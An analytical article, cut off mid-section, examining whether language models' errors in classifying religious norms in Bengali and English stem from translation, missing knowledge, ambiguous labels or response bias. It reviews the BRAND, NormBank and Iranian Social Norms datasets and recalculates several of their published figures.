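# When language models misjudge religious and moral norms: translation effects or missing knowledge?

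## What can go wrong when a model classifies a religious norm?

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text by predicting the likely next fragment over and over. People now ask these models about religion, such as whether a Muslim may take out a mortgage or whether a Hindu may eat beef. To test how reliable the answers are, researchers often use a simpler task called norm classification. They give the model a norm, which is a statement of conduct that a religion or society requires, permits or forbids, and have it pick one label from a fixed set.

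Models often pick the wrong label for a religious norm, and their choice can change with the language of the question. Some researchers blame translation, while others conclude that the models know too little about the religion. Both explanations are sometimes right, but errors can also arise at many other steps between a religious ruling and a reported score.

### How a norm test works

*Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?* (Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,417 norms from Islam, Hinduism, Christianity and Buddhism, each in Bengali and English. One norm reads "Avoid charging extra money on top of the loaned amount". Each norm comes with a religion and a reference label, which is the answer the test's makers count as correct. The label is Expected for conduct that believers widely accept and encourage, Normal for conduct that they tolerate but don't prefer, and Taboo for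 conduct that is unusual or that they strongly discourage.

The researcher then sends the model a prompt containing the religion, the norm, the three labels with their definitions, and an instruction to reply with one word. Accuracy is the share of items for which the model's reply matches the reference label. Items that exist in two languages are called parallel items, and the researcher can compare the replies to each one across the two languages.

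When the loan norm is paired with Islam, the natural reference label is Expected. The norm describes a person who avoids *riba*, or unlawful gain, which Islamic law forbids and which most jurists take to include interest on loans.

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is. About 61% of the norms in this test are labeled Expected, so a program that always answered "Expected" would score about 61% with no knowledge of any religion. On the norms specific to Islam, where 348 of 454 are labeled Expected, it would score 77%.

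### What a model learns from unequal amounts of text

A multilingual model uses the same set of internal numbers, called parameters, for every language. Training adjusts these parameters to improve the model's predictions on the text its developers have collected. That text usually contains far more English than Bengali, although Bengali has more than 270 million speakers.

The imbalance affects the model's basic command of a language. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured grammatical knowledge across 101 languages. Google's Gemma 3 models scored close to chance in the group of languages with the least text. A model that weak in a language will fail a norm test for reasons unrelated to religion.

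It also affects which facts the model learns from, since some facts appear in every encyclopedia and others mainly in local books. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) compiled a test in 91 languages, mostly from local examinations, and sorted the questions by how well English reference works document the answers. Four commercial models from 2026 scored on average 14.5 points lower on facts recorded mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about a region. The Islamic ban on interest is surely widely documented, but the customs of a small Buddhist community in Bangladesh may not be.

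In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers and found that training coverage was one of the strongest predictors of performance. But results also depended on how the software splits words into fragments before the model processes them, on the language of the prompt, and on who wrote and checked the test.

### From a ruling to a score

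The first possible error arises before any model is involved, when someone turns a religious tradition into a single reference label. They may get the label wrong or choose one side of a live dispute. The loan norm seems safe from this error. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions on Islamic finance, includes the ban on *riba* among the principles on which the schools of Islamic law agree, and 74% of its samples test rulings of that sort.

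A small change of wording makes the norm disputed. El-Gamal (2003), in *"Interest" and the Paradox of Contemporary Islamic Law and Finance*, reports that the Islamic Research Institute of Al-Azhar, the centre of Sunni learning in Cairo, ruled in December 2002 that banks may fix their depositors' returns in advance. A month later the council of the Islamic Jurisprudence Academy, an international body, rejected the ruling and held that all bank interest is *riba*. Both sides continued to condemn interest-bearing loans. "Avoid interest on a loan" therefore has a fairly secure label, unlike "avoid interest on a savings account". Some jurists dispute even the loan version. Benazeer (2025), in *Is the 'Riba' Identical to Bank Interest?*, lists jurists who accept modern bank interest, along with a 1938 ruling to the same effect by a leading Muslim organisation in Indonesia.

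If a model follows one recognised school of religious law and the test's makers had another in mind, the test counts a difference of opinion as an error. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a set of 10,013 multiple-choice questions on Islamic knowledge, makes this objection to scoring answers about religious law as simply correct or incorrect.

Suppose the test's makers are translating an Arabic source and need an English word for *riba*. Benazeer compared 94 English translations of the Qur'an published between 1649 and 2023. Of these, 67 use "usury", 13 use "interest", 12 use both and two leave the term in Arabic. The choice matters because the ten dictionaries Benazeer consulted define usury with words such as excessive, unfair or illegal. An ordinary bank manager could accept the advice "avoid usury", but "avoid interest" rules out the bank's main business. Benazeer argues that "usury" is the accurate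 translation, but the count supports this less than it seems to, because some of the translations are centuries old and "usury" in older English could mean any interest at all. A translator who picks either word takes a position in the jurists' dispute. The phrase "extra money on top of the loaned amount" avoids the choice but loses the religious weight of the original term.

A model may misread the prompt. The loan norm is easy to misread because it describes avoiding an act. A model that responds to the act itself, charging interest, will return Taboo, which is the wrong label even though the model has the ruling right. A model may also blur the definitions of the labels, treating Expected and Normal as if both meant "allowed".

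When a prompt doesn't specify whose rule applies, a model can assume the wrong one. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) separated this mistake from ignorance of the rule in *Right Frame, Wrong Rule*. They wrote 304 financial questions that have one correct answer under Islamic standards and another under Western regulation. For a late loan payment, the Islamic answer is a penalty that goes to charity, with no compounding, and the Western answer is a late fee plus accrued interest. Each question also offers an incorrect answer for each framework, so a reply shows both which framework the model selected and whether it got the rule right.

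Under the strongest cue, the larger openly available models in the study selected an Islamic answer 97% of the time, but between 57% and 66% of those answers were false. Choosing at random between the two Islamic options would have been wrong half the time. The test was hard by design, because the false options kept the correct technical vocabulary and hid two or three errors of substance. The results are therefore weaker evidence about how models handle a rule as plain as the ban on interest. They still show that a model can identify a question as being about Islamic law and lack knowledge of that law.

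### Missing facts and facts out of reach

A wrong answer of that kind may come from a knowledge gap, where the model has no usable form of the needed fact in any language, or from an access failure, where it can produce the fact in one language but not in another. A single wrong answer is not enough to tell which of the two caused it.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell stored facts from missing ones, though they varied the wording of questions and not the language. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models several questions about each fact, asking each question eight times. They excluded replies that could not be graded as right or wrong. A model encodes a fact if more than half of its remaining answers are correct on at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage up to the point where the fact appears.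 It knows the fact if more than half are correct on each of four questions without the passage, two of which run in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. The standard for encoding is lenient because success on one task is enough to show that the fact is stored, while the standard for knowing is strict because knowledge should survive a change of phrasing.

By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the storage figures probably overstate how much the models have stored about religious norms, especially local ones. The gap between storage and recall still applies to these norms. If rewording a question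 can stop a model from recalling a fact it has stored, changing the language plausibly can too.

Romanou and colleagues come closer to the cross-language case, because they paired each question with an English translation. On 13.6% of the region-specific questions, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language, and a knowledge gap is the most plausible explanation. A correct answer in only one language suggests an access failure, but Romanou and colleagues warn that a poor translation can produce the same pattern. GPT-5.5 made their translations, and people did not check all of them.

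A model that has learned the rule and retrieves it must still apply it to reach a verdict. It may weigh the ban against other considerations, such as a lender's costs or a borrower's consent, and the weighting may change with the language. The model might then classify the loan norm as an obligation in English but as optional in Bengali. Hossain and colleagues describe this kind of pattern, in which errors tend to be stricter in English and more lenient in Bengali.

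Response bias, a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the item, could also cause this tilt. A model that favours "Expected" in English and the Bengali word for "Normal" in Bengali would look strict in English and lenient in Bengali, even if it didn't assess the norms at all. On the loan norm, favouring "Expected" even gives the correct answer. A mirrored item, "Charge extra money on top of the loaned amount", would reveal the bias because its correct label is "Taboo".

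### Why a translation artifact is not the same as a language effect

A translation artifact is an error caused by a test item whose meaning, tone or difficulty changed in translation. If the Arabic source forbids all interest and the English version says "avoid usury", a careful human reader who knows only English will make the same mistake as the model, and a better translation will prevent it.

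A language effect is any change in a model's answers caused by the language used, and it can occur even when the translation is faithful. If bilingual scholars of Islamic law accept English and Bengali versions of the loan norm as equivalent, but the model answers Expected to the English version and Normal to the Bengali one, the translation is not at fault. The model may be less proficient in Bengali, retrieve the rule only through English, weigh the rule differently, or choose a different label more often in Bengali. The effect could also appear without any translation, if scholars wrote the norm separately in each language.

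Even a careful check of the translation can therefore rule out only the artifact, not the language effect. The two can also mask each other. If an English version softens a norm and the model tends to be strict in English, the two effects may cancel, and the scores in the two languages will then agree only by coincidence.

### What "translation or knowledge" leaves out

A model's answer can be marked wrong even when the translation is sound and the model has learned the norm. The reference label may be contested, the model may have labelled the act instead of its avoidance, or it may be unable to recall the rule in that language. People often infer missing knowledge after ruling out a translation error, but that inference holds only if these other causes are ruled out too.

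Persistence, the same error on the same item in more than one language, rules out a fault peculiar to one language. It suggests ignorance more strongly than an error in a single language does, but a wrong reference label or a steady preference for one label would also produce the same apparent error in every language. The causes can also combine. A model that knows a rule poorly is more likely to fall back on its usual label, so response bias will tend to show most where the model knows least.

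Different causes of error need different fixes. A better translation corrects an item whose meaning changed in translation, but it does not help a model that lacks the rule. Calderon and colleagues recommend larger models or wider training data for facts that a model never stored. They suggest later stages of training and reasoning before the answer for facts that it stored but cannot recall. Clearer labels help where informed believers would disagree about whether a practice is Expected or Normal, a disagreement that more training text in Bengali would not settle. Source retrieval, in which a program looks up a passage from a religious authority and adds it to the prompt, can supply a missing rule or help the model recall a stored one. On the savings-account version of the norm, though, the result would depend on whether the program retrieved the Al-Azhar ruling or the rebuttal.

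## What did the Bengali–English study of four religions find, and does its conclusion follow?

Hossain and colleagues, whose test includes the loan norm, attribute models' mislabeling of norms to "deeper structural limitations in religious knowledge representation rather than translation artifacts". Their data partly support this, because many errors occur in both languages and translation is unlikely to explain those. But the study cannot separate the effects of missing knowledge from those of unclear labels or a misleading prompt, and several of its published figures are wrong.

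### How the researchers built and ran the test

The dataset, BRAND (Bilingual Religious Accountable Norm Dataset), focuses on religion in Bangladesh. The researchers class 1,640 of its 2,417 norms as specific to one religion and 777 as general, meaning several religions share them.

About 30% of the norms come from religious books and scholarly publications. ChatGPT and DeepSeek generated the other 70%, from prompts that asked for detailed information about an aspect of a religion and for its dos and don'ts. The researchers removed repetitive, inaccurate and irrelevant output. They did not test ChatGPT or DeepSeek, since that could have biased the results.

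Two experts with master's degrees in religion and culture then independently checked every item for accuracy, tone and meaning in Bengali and English. Like the researchers, they came from different religious backgrounds and read both languages. The researchers corrected or removed the items that the experts questioned. This review helps protect against mistranslation, but it protects less against wrong labels, because two people cannot supply an insider's view of four religions. The account of the review gives no figure for annotator agreement, which is how often people labelling the same item independently choose the same label.

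The paper is unclear about whether the Bengali or the English version of each norm is the translation. According to its dataset description, AI models produced text in both languages, but its conclusion mentions translating the norms into English later. If the English versions are the translations, any translation artifacts should mostly lower the English scores, yet the models generally do better in English.

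Earlier work on Bengali, such as *Social Bias in Large Language Models For Bangla* (Sadhu, Saha and Shahriyar, 2025), examined gender and religious bias in the text that models generate. In BRAND, models instead give a classification, which can be compared with a reference label. *Beyond neutrality* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at BRAC University in Bangladesh, shares BRAND's dataset and abstract, so it adds no independent evidence.

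The researchers used three prompts, each in both languages and each demanding a one-word reply:

- The label prompt is the norm classification prompt described earlier. The researchers used it only for the specific norms.
- The religion prompt gives a specific norm with its label, and asks which of the four religions it belongs to.
- The scope prompt gives a general norm with its label, and asks whether the norm is specific or general. A model that answers "Specific" must then name a religion.

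The researchers ran these prompts on five models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3 70B from Meta, Mistral Saba 24B from the French company Mistral, Qwen3 32B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 4B and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. The number before the B is the model's parameter count in billions. Mistral Saba had extra training on South Asian text. The researchers set every model to give its most likely answer and discarded blank or irrelevant replies.

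### Naming the religion behind a norm

The religion prompt produced the largest differences between the two languages. Llama 3 70B named the correct religion for 48.3% of the Buddhist norms in Bengali and 75.8% in English, but for over 96% of the Islamic norms in both. The table gives these percentages for each model, with Bengali first and English second.

| Model | Islam | Hinduism | Christianity | Buddhism |
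|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 98.7 / 96.1 | 72.9 / 84.6 | 58.6 / 73.6 | 48.3 / 75.8 |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 98.9 / 95.0 | 58.4 / 70.8 | 44.5 / 81.4 | 46.5 / 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.9 / 85.0 | 59.3 / 71.0 | 50.2 / 94.2 | 40.8 / 63.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.1 / 92.6 | 81.1 / 80.6 | 69.5 / 80.3 | 60.5 / 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, as published | 99.3 / 95.0 | 83.6 / 70.8 | 66.9 / 81.4 | 60.0 / 60.6 |
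| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English recalculated | 99.3 / 91.6 | 83.6 / 84.5 | 66.9 / 86.7 | 60.0 / 74.3 |

The last row is not in the paper. It is there because Gemini's four published English figures are identical to Mistral's, and a coincidence on all four is very unlikely. Another table in the study makes it possible to check, because it breaks the same accuracy down by label. For Hindu norms in English, Gemini named the right religion for 88.9% of the Normal norms, 85.5% of the Expected ones and 74.7% of the Taboo ones. BRAND has 141, 281 and 92 Hindu norms with those labels, 514 in all. Gemini's overall accuracy on Hinduism should therefore be:

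(141 × 88.9 + 281 × 85.5 + 92 × 74.7) ÷ 514 = 84.5%

The published figure for Gemini is 70.8%. The same calculation for Mistral gives 70.7%, so Mistral's row was almost certainly copied into Gemini's place by mistake. The method reproduces the published figures in all the other rows to within 0.6 percentage points.

The correction removes one reported finding. Hossain and colleagues write that Gemini's accuracy on Hinduism drops notably in English, from 83.6% to 70.8%, but the recalculated English figure is about one point higher than the Bengali one. Gemini's gain on Buddhism in English grows from less than one point to about 14. The correction also strengthens the study's broader result, because the corrected figures show all five models recognising Christian and Buddhist norms clearly better in English.

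The near-perfect scores on Islam are less impressive than they look. In Bengali, Mistral answered "Islam" for about 449 of the 454 Islamic norms. But it also misidentified 41.6% of the 514 Hindu norms and labelled 96.3% of those "Islam", or about 206 norms. By the same calculation, it gave that answer for about 190 Christian norms and 98 Buddhist ones. Mistral therefore answered "Islam" about 943 times and was right in about 48% of those cases. A bias towards answering "Islam" probably explains part of its high score. Why Bengali prompts lead to that answer is a separate question about what a model associates with a language.

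The BRAND paper takes the high scores as a sign that the models represent Islamic concepts robustly. But recognising that a norm is Islamic requires much less than knowing what Islam teaches. Hasan's *BIICK-Bench* tests that knowledge with 50 multiple-choice questions, written in Bengali and drawn from an introductory course on Islamic creed. Of 14 openly available models, 13 scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, including Llama-3-8B at 24% and Mistral-7B at 26%. The exception was Gemma-7B, at 64%. These models are smaller than most tested on BRAND, and 50 questions make a short test. Still, translation cannot explain the low scores, because the questions were not translated, although weak Bengali could.

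The paper also overstates how often models mistake other religions' practices for Islamic ones. In its discussion, it says that Llama, Mistral and Gemini mislabel Hindu and Christian practices in Bengali as Islamic more than 80% of the time, but the underlying figures are shares of the errors, not of all the norms. Gemini misidentified 16.4% of the Hindu norms and labelled 85.9% of those Islamic, which is about 14% of all the Hindu norms. The highest such figure for the three models is about 47%, for Mistral on Christian norms.

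### Choosing the label

The label prompt matters most for the conclusion about religious knowledge. For each reference label, this table gives the percentage of norms that the models labelled correctly, again with Bengali first.

| Model | Expected | Normal | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.6 / 88.3 | 10.0 / 8.2 | 80.2 / 88.2 |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 46.8 / 81.3 | 43.6 / 14.7 | 79.4 / 89.4 |
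| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 / 84.6 | 0 / 1.4 | 82.6 / 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.6 / 89.5 | 35.1 / 9.0 | 78.5 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.7 / not known | 32.8 / not known | 76.3 / not known |

Gemini's published English figures are again identical to Mistral's, and this time the study has no second table that gives the correct ones. The English results by label therefore come from four models instead of five.

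Every model does worst on norms labelled Normal, which may be due to the label as much as to the models. Of the specific norms, 976 are labelled Expected, 422 Normal and 242 Taboo. When the accuracies are weighted by these counts, every model does better in English than in Bengali. Llama scores 68% in English and 64% in Bengali, Mistral 65% and 51%, Gemma 61% and 54%, and Qwen 67% and 56%. Always answering "Expected" would score 59.5%, more than Mistral, Gemma or Qwen scored in Bengali.

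### General norms and the supposed exclusion of Buddhism

The scope prompt was meant to reveal favouritism. A model that assigns a norm shared by several religions to only one of them may be favouring that religion. The table gives the percentage of general norms that each model classified as general, then the percentage of its errors that assigned a norm to each religion.

| Model | Recognised as general | Islam | Hinduism | Christianity | Buddhism |
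|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8 / 96.1 | 76.2 / 42.9 | 11.6 / 14.3 | 2.3 / 28.6 | 9.9 / 14.3 |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 96.9 / 90.8 | 45.8 / 43.1 | 20.8 / 8.3 | 33.3 / 38.9 | 0 / 9.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.0 / 64.5 | 89.2 / 11.6 | 4.3 / 6.5 | 3.2 / 72.5 | 3.2 / 9.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.5 / 96.9 | 57.1 / 41.7 | 11.6 / 16.7 | 8.0 / 41.7 | 23.3 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.1 / 97.7 | 57.1 / 27.8 | 28.6 / 16.7 | 14.3 / 38.9 | 0 / 16.7 |

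In Bengali, Islam has the largest share of every model's errors. In English, Christianity has the largest share for Gemma and Gemini and ties with Islam for Qwen.

The accuracy figures are not very informative, because the researchers used this prompt only on general norms. A model that answered "General" every time would score 100% without distinguishing the two kinds. The paper's discussion also says that all the models do substantially better on this task in English, but in its table only Llama and Qwen do. Mistral, Gemma and Gemini do worse, Gemma by more than 23 points.

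Hossain and colleagues put most weight on the finding that when Gemini and Mistral wrongly tied a general norm to one religion in Bengali, that religion was never Buddhism. The researchers infer that these models have effectively excluded Buddhism from their predictions and are accurate because they have absorbed the bias of their training text more completely.

The percentages are based on very few errors. Gemini missed 0.89% of 777 norms, or 7, and its published shares of 57.14%, 28.57% and 14.29% correspond to 4, 2 and 1 of those errors. Mistral missed 3.07%, or 24, and its shares correspond to 11 errors for Islam, 5 for Hinduism and 8 for Christianity. Qwen's zero in English is also based on 24 errors.

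Gemini's seven errors are too few to support any claim about Buddhism. If it had picked among the four religions at random, it would still have missed Buddhism in all seven cases about 13% of the time (0.75^7). Mistral's 24 errors are better evidence, since random choice would miss Buddhism in all of them only about once in a thousand tries. Mistral probably does choose Buddhism less often than the other religions here. But even if it chose Buddhism in 11% of its errors on average, it would still not have chosen it in any of 24 errors about 6% of the time, so the data are consistent with a low rate as well as with never choosing it.

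The religion prompt gives a more direct reason to doubt the claim, because both models still predicted Buddhism in Bengali. Of the 272 Buddhist norms, Gemini correctly answered "Buddhism" for about 163 (60%) and Mistral for about 126.

### From persistent errors to missing knowledge

The authors' conclusion about the cause of label errors takes up only a few sentences, and they do not set it out as a formal argument. To work, it needs four premises:

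1. Models fail to separate what a religion encourages from what it merely permits, and fall back on the neutral label Normal.
2. They make these errors whichever language the prompt is in.
3. An error that occurs in both languages does not come from translation.
4. An error that does not come from translation comes from the way the model represents religious knowledge.

The models clearly have trouble separating Expected from Normal, but they tend to fall back on Normal only in Bengali. In English, the paper reports that the models label more than 90% of the Normal norms Expected and that most wrong answers are "Expected". The discussion of religious knowledge does not account for this, although the results section and another part of the discussion report it.

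The models that look lenient in Bengali and strict in English are responding to the language, which is a problem for the claim that the errors "transcend linguistic influences". Mistral labelled 46.8% of the Expected norms correctly in Bengali and 81.3% in English. Switching the prompt to English could not have supplied missing facts. Mistral may have failed to access its knowledge in Bengali, or it may have been biased towards answering "Expected" in English.

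Some errors must nevertheless persist in both languages. The study compares total error rates rather than answers to the same item in each language, and totals usually cannot establish persistence. Llama mislabelled 16.4% of the Expected norms in Bengali and 11.7% in English, and these could be mostly the same norms or entirely different ones. But its error rates on Normal norms, 90% in Bengali and 91.8% in English, are so high that the two sets of errors must overlap. If nearly all the norms received a usable answer in both languages, Llama got at least 81.8% wrong both times (90 + 91.8 − 100). By the same calculation, the minimum is about 99% for Gemma, 56% for Qwen and 42% for Mistral. The paper does not make this argument, but it is the best support its tables offer for persistence.

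It is also good evidence against translation as the main cause of those errors. A mistranslated English sentence cannot make a model fail on the Bengali original, and bilingual experts had checked both versions. The authors are probably right on the narrow point that mistranslation does not account for most of the failures on Normal.

Both versions can still share a fault from the original item. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, cite an English science question that says "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets". The German version faithfully reproduces the mistake, so they count it as a source error rather than a translation error. Such faults are not rare, even in well-known tests. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports changes to 22 English questions, or 8.8%, in a widely used set of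 mathematics problems, mostly because the questions were ambiguous, and faithful translations of the originals had the same ambiguity.

The program that marks the answers can also cause persistent errors. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of a test of how well models follow instructions in Indian languages. One check, meant to count how often a letter appeared, silently replaced letters outside the basic Latin alphabet with random Latin ones. Models could therefore fail it across Indian languages even when they had followed the instruction. The same work found that AI translators sometimes correct a faulty source question instead of translating it as written. The fault then affects only one language and looks like a language effect.

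These examples come from mathematics, science and instruction-following, so they do not show that BRAND has the same faults. But BRAND's two versions also share reference labels, three categories and a ban on explanations, so a wrong label or vague definition would tend to affect both.

The remaining step, from "not translation" to "religious knowledge", is the weakest of the four. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to flag test items that were probably mislabelled, then checked them by hand. One recurring group had no stable single best answer, including some items where the answer depends on convention. Hossain and colleagues give religious examples of this themselves, noting that some Buddhists are strict vegetarians while others eat meat, and that the rules on alcohol vary across Hindu traditions. A model might have this knowledge and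 still have to answer in one word, which the test then compares with one mainstream interpretation.

BRAND's scores could also be wrong because of how the dataset was made. If ChatGPT or DeepSeek got a norm wrong and the experts' review missed the mistake, a tested model that made the same mistake would gain a point, and one that answered correctly would lose a point.

The Bengali–English study also draws on earlier research on caste and religion, including its description of a "winner-take-all" pattern. That phrase matches *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. The stories featured the dominant religious and caste groups far more often than census figures would predict, and asking for "a different story" reduced the imbalance only slightly. This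 is solid evidence about whom a model writes about by default, but it has little bearing on label errors, because a model that keeps describing Hindu weddings may still know the rules of a Muslim one. The published prompts are also in English, so the stories cannot separate a knowledge gap from a translation problem.

### How much agreement between models proves

The best argument for the study's conclusion is that five models from four companies, ranging from 4 billion to at least 70 billion parameters, all did badly on Normal, so a quirk of one model cannot explain the result.

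Research on other subjects shows that models can share real misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often encouraged by an attractive wrong option. That reading is plausible because, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the reference answer, so few of those answers are likely to be wrong.

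On BRAND, the corresponding figure is much lower for one label, Normal. In English, the four models with usable figures labelled 8.2%, 14.7%, 1.4% and 9.0% of the Normal norms correctly. Even if no two models were right about the same norm, together they would have labelled only 33.3% correctly. So none of the four gave the reference label for at least two thirds of the Normal norms, or about 281 of 422. The models may all be wrong about these norms, but when all four miss so many, the labels need checking too.

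Other researchers use this kind of agreement to find faulty test items. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) took medical exam questions that all twelve of their main models had missed and selected for inspection those on which at least eight models agreed on the same unofficial answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes the expectation behind such checks, which is that strong models will often disagree with a wrong reference answer and will disagree among themselves when a question is badly written. The models on BRAND mostly agreed with one another that the Normal norms were Expected. This is as consistent with a wrong or overly fine label as with a shared misconception, though most of these models were not the strongest of their time.

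Agreement between five models is also weaker evidence than agreement between five independent people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. BRAND has only two wrong labels for each norm, so two mistaken models would agree half the time by chance.

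Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that practice varies between sects and regions and that BRAND records only mainstream interpretations. They tested only models with free access, which differ greatly in size, and they say that their prompts may not have suited every model. They also warn that the patterns they found may not hold for other datasets or language models.

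## Are the labels clear enough for a wrong answer to show ignorance?

Every model in the Bengali–English study did worst on the norms labelled Normal. If informed people also disagree about which norms are Normal, a model can get that label wrong in both languages despite having good knowledge of the religion. The three labels come from earlier work on everyday manners, where they had a different purpose.

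### Where the three labels came from

*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 155,000 norms about behaviour in places such as cafes, classrooms and dentists' offices. Paid annotators in the United States were given a setting and a behaviour, and wrote circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, a customer may drink coffee in a cafe, but a barista on duty may not. The corresponding labels in the released data are "expected", "normal" and "taboo".

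Each definition combines a rule with a probability. An act counts as expected if duty requires it or if people very probably do it, and as unexpected if a rule forbids it or if people very rarely do it. In the data, sweeping an auditorium floor is labeled taboo for a ticket taker, although it is unusual and not really forbidden. Ziems and colleagues wanted to describe how people behave, and told users not to treat the norms as advice.

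They also chose not to measure quality by annotator agreement, because the task was creative and subjective. Instead, they asked other people to rate a sample, who judged only 55% of the human-written situations correct. One annotator marked honouring ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal, while another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected.

Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?*, adapted the labels for a dataset called Iranian Social Norms. BRAND has the same labels and nearly the same fields as the Iranian dataset. The definitions changed along the way:

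| Dataset | Expected | Normal | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormBank | Required by duty, or very likely | Permitted, or moderately likely | Forbidden or stigmatised, or very unlikely |
| Iranian Social Norms (prompt) | Widely accepted | Tolerated or permissible, but not necessarily common or preferred | Uncommon, atypical |
| BRAND (prompt) | Widely accepted and encouraged | Tolerated or permissible, but not necessarily preferred | Atypical or strongly discouraged |

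"Widely accepted" is a much weaker standard than "required by duty", since people accept many things that nobody has to do. For example, the Iranian dataset gives the label "Normal" to a Muslim handing out votive food (food given to fulfil a vow) at a mosque. "Expected" would be a reasonable answer, because Iranians widely accept the custom. BRAND's definition is tighter because it adds encouragement, but it leaves unclear how to label an act that believers widely accept and nobody encourages.

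The prompts also lost context. NormBank attaches an average of 2.6 conditions to each norm, because the same behaviour can change label with the situation. The Iranian prompt still gives the setting and, where relevant, details such as the person's sex or religion. For instance, singing loudly and dancing at a bazaar is Normal for men and Taboo for women. BRAND records such details too, but its label prompt includes only the religion and the norm. Hossain and colleagues list a particular setting, such as a home or a place of worship, for 1,058 of their 2,417 norms. The model has to guess the setting unless the norm's wording mentions it.

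### The Iranian study

Saffari and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to generate 2,100 norms in Farsi, which three native speakers edited and cut to 1,500. Three annotators then labelled each norm independently, without using Claude's labels, and the majority label was final. Later additions brought the total to 1,699 norms, of which 44.9% are Expected, 31.1% Normal and 24.0% Taboo. Claude translated the norms into English, and the annotators checked the translations twice.

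The researchers tested six models in October 2024. They gave each model the norms in English and in Farsi, but kept the instructions and label definitions in English. They tried each version with and without the words "in Iran".

The paper measures performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For Taboo, precision is the share of the model's "Taboo" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of taboo norms it finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either rate is low. About 408 of the norms are Taboo. In the paper's error analysis, GPT-4o missed 115 of them and wrongly called 118 other norms taboo. It therefore found 293, which gives a recall of 293 ÷ 408 = 71.8%, a precision of 293 ÷ 411 = 71.3% and an F1 of about 0.715. This matches GPT-4o's published score for English norms without a country.

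This table gives each model's F1 on Normal, then its average F1 over all three labels, weighted by how common they are.

| Model | English | English, Iran named | Farsi | Farsi, Iran named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.015 / 0.481 | 0.004 / 0.498 | 0.004 / 0.462 | 0.000 / 0.463 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.033 / 0.491 | 0.015 / 0.514 | 0.266 / 0.538 | 0.308 / 0.546 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.283 / 0.564 | 0.316 / 0.611 | 0.235 / 0.539 | 0.192 / 0.531 |
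| Qwen2 7B | 0.026 / 0.502 | 0.022 / 0.525 | 0.004 / 0.489 | 0.000 / 0.488 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.371 / 0.577 | 0.212 / 0.578 | 0.443 / 0.385 | 0.366 / 0.532 |
| GPT-4o | 0.219 / 0.577 | 0.194 / 0.609 | 0.109 / 0.570 | 0.134 / 0.581 |

When the norms were in English, naming Iran raised every model's average, though Aya's rose by only 0.001. It improved all six models' scores on Taboo by 0.05 to 0.15, which suggests that the models had some information about Iranian taboos but did not use it until the prompt named the country. It lowered five of the six models' scores on Normal, so a wrong assumption about the country does not explain their failure on that label. When the norms were in Farsi, naming Iran changed five of the six averages by 0.011 or less, perhaps because a norm in Farsi already suggests Iran. The exception was Aya, which had done very badly on Expected when the prompt did not name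 Iran.

Most of the models behaved as if they had only two labels, allowed and forbidden. A program that recognised every taboo and called everything else Expected would score 0 on Normal, 0.74 on Expected and 0.57 on average. Llama 3.1, given the norms in English with Iran named, scored 0.015 on Normal, 0.734 on Expected and 0.751 on Taboo.

The Normal label also affects the study's main finding about culture, that GPT-4o does significantly worse on norms specific to Iran. The paper reports an average F1 of 0.55 on these norms and 0.61 on general ones. But its figures for general norms match GPT-4o's scores on the whole dataset to two decimal places, so it is probably comparing the Iran-specific norms with all the norms. If so, nearly half of the gap comes from the mix of labels. About 36% of the Iran-specific norms are labeled Normal, compared with 31% of all norms, and that difference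 alone would lower the average from 0.61 to 0.58.

### How often people choose the same label

Saffari and colleagues measured annotator agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

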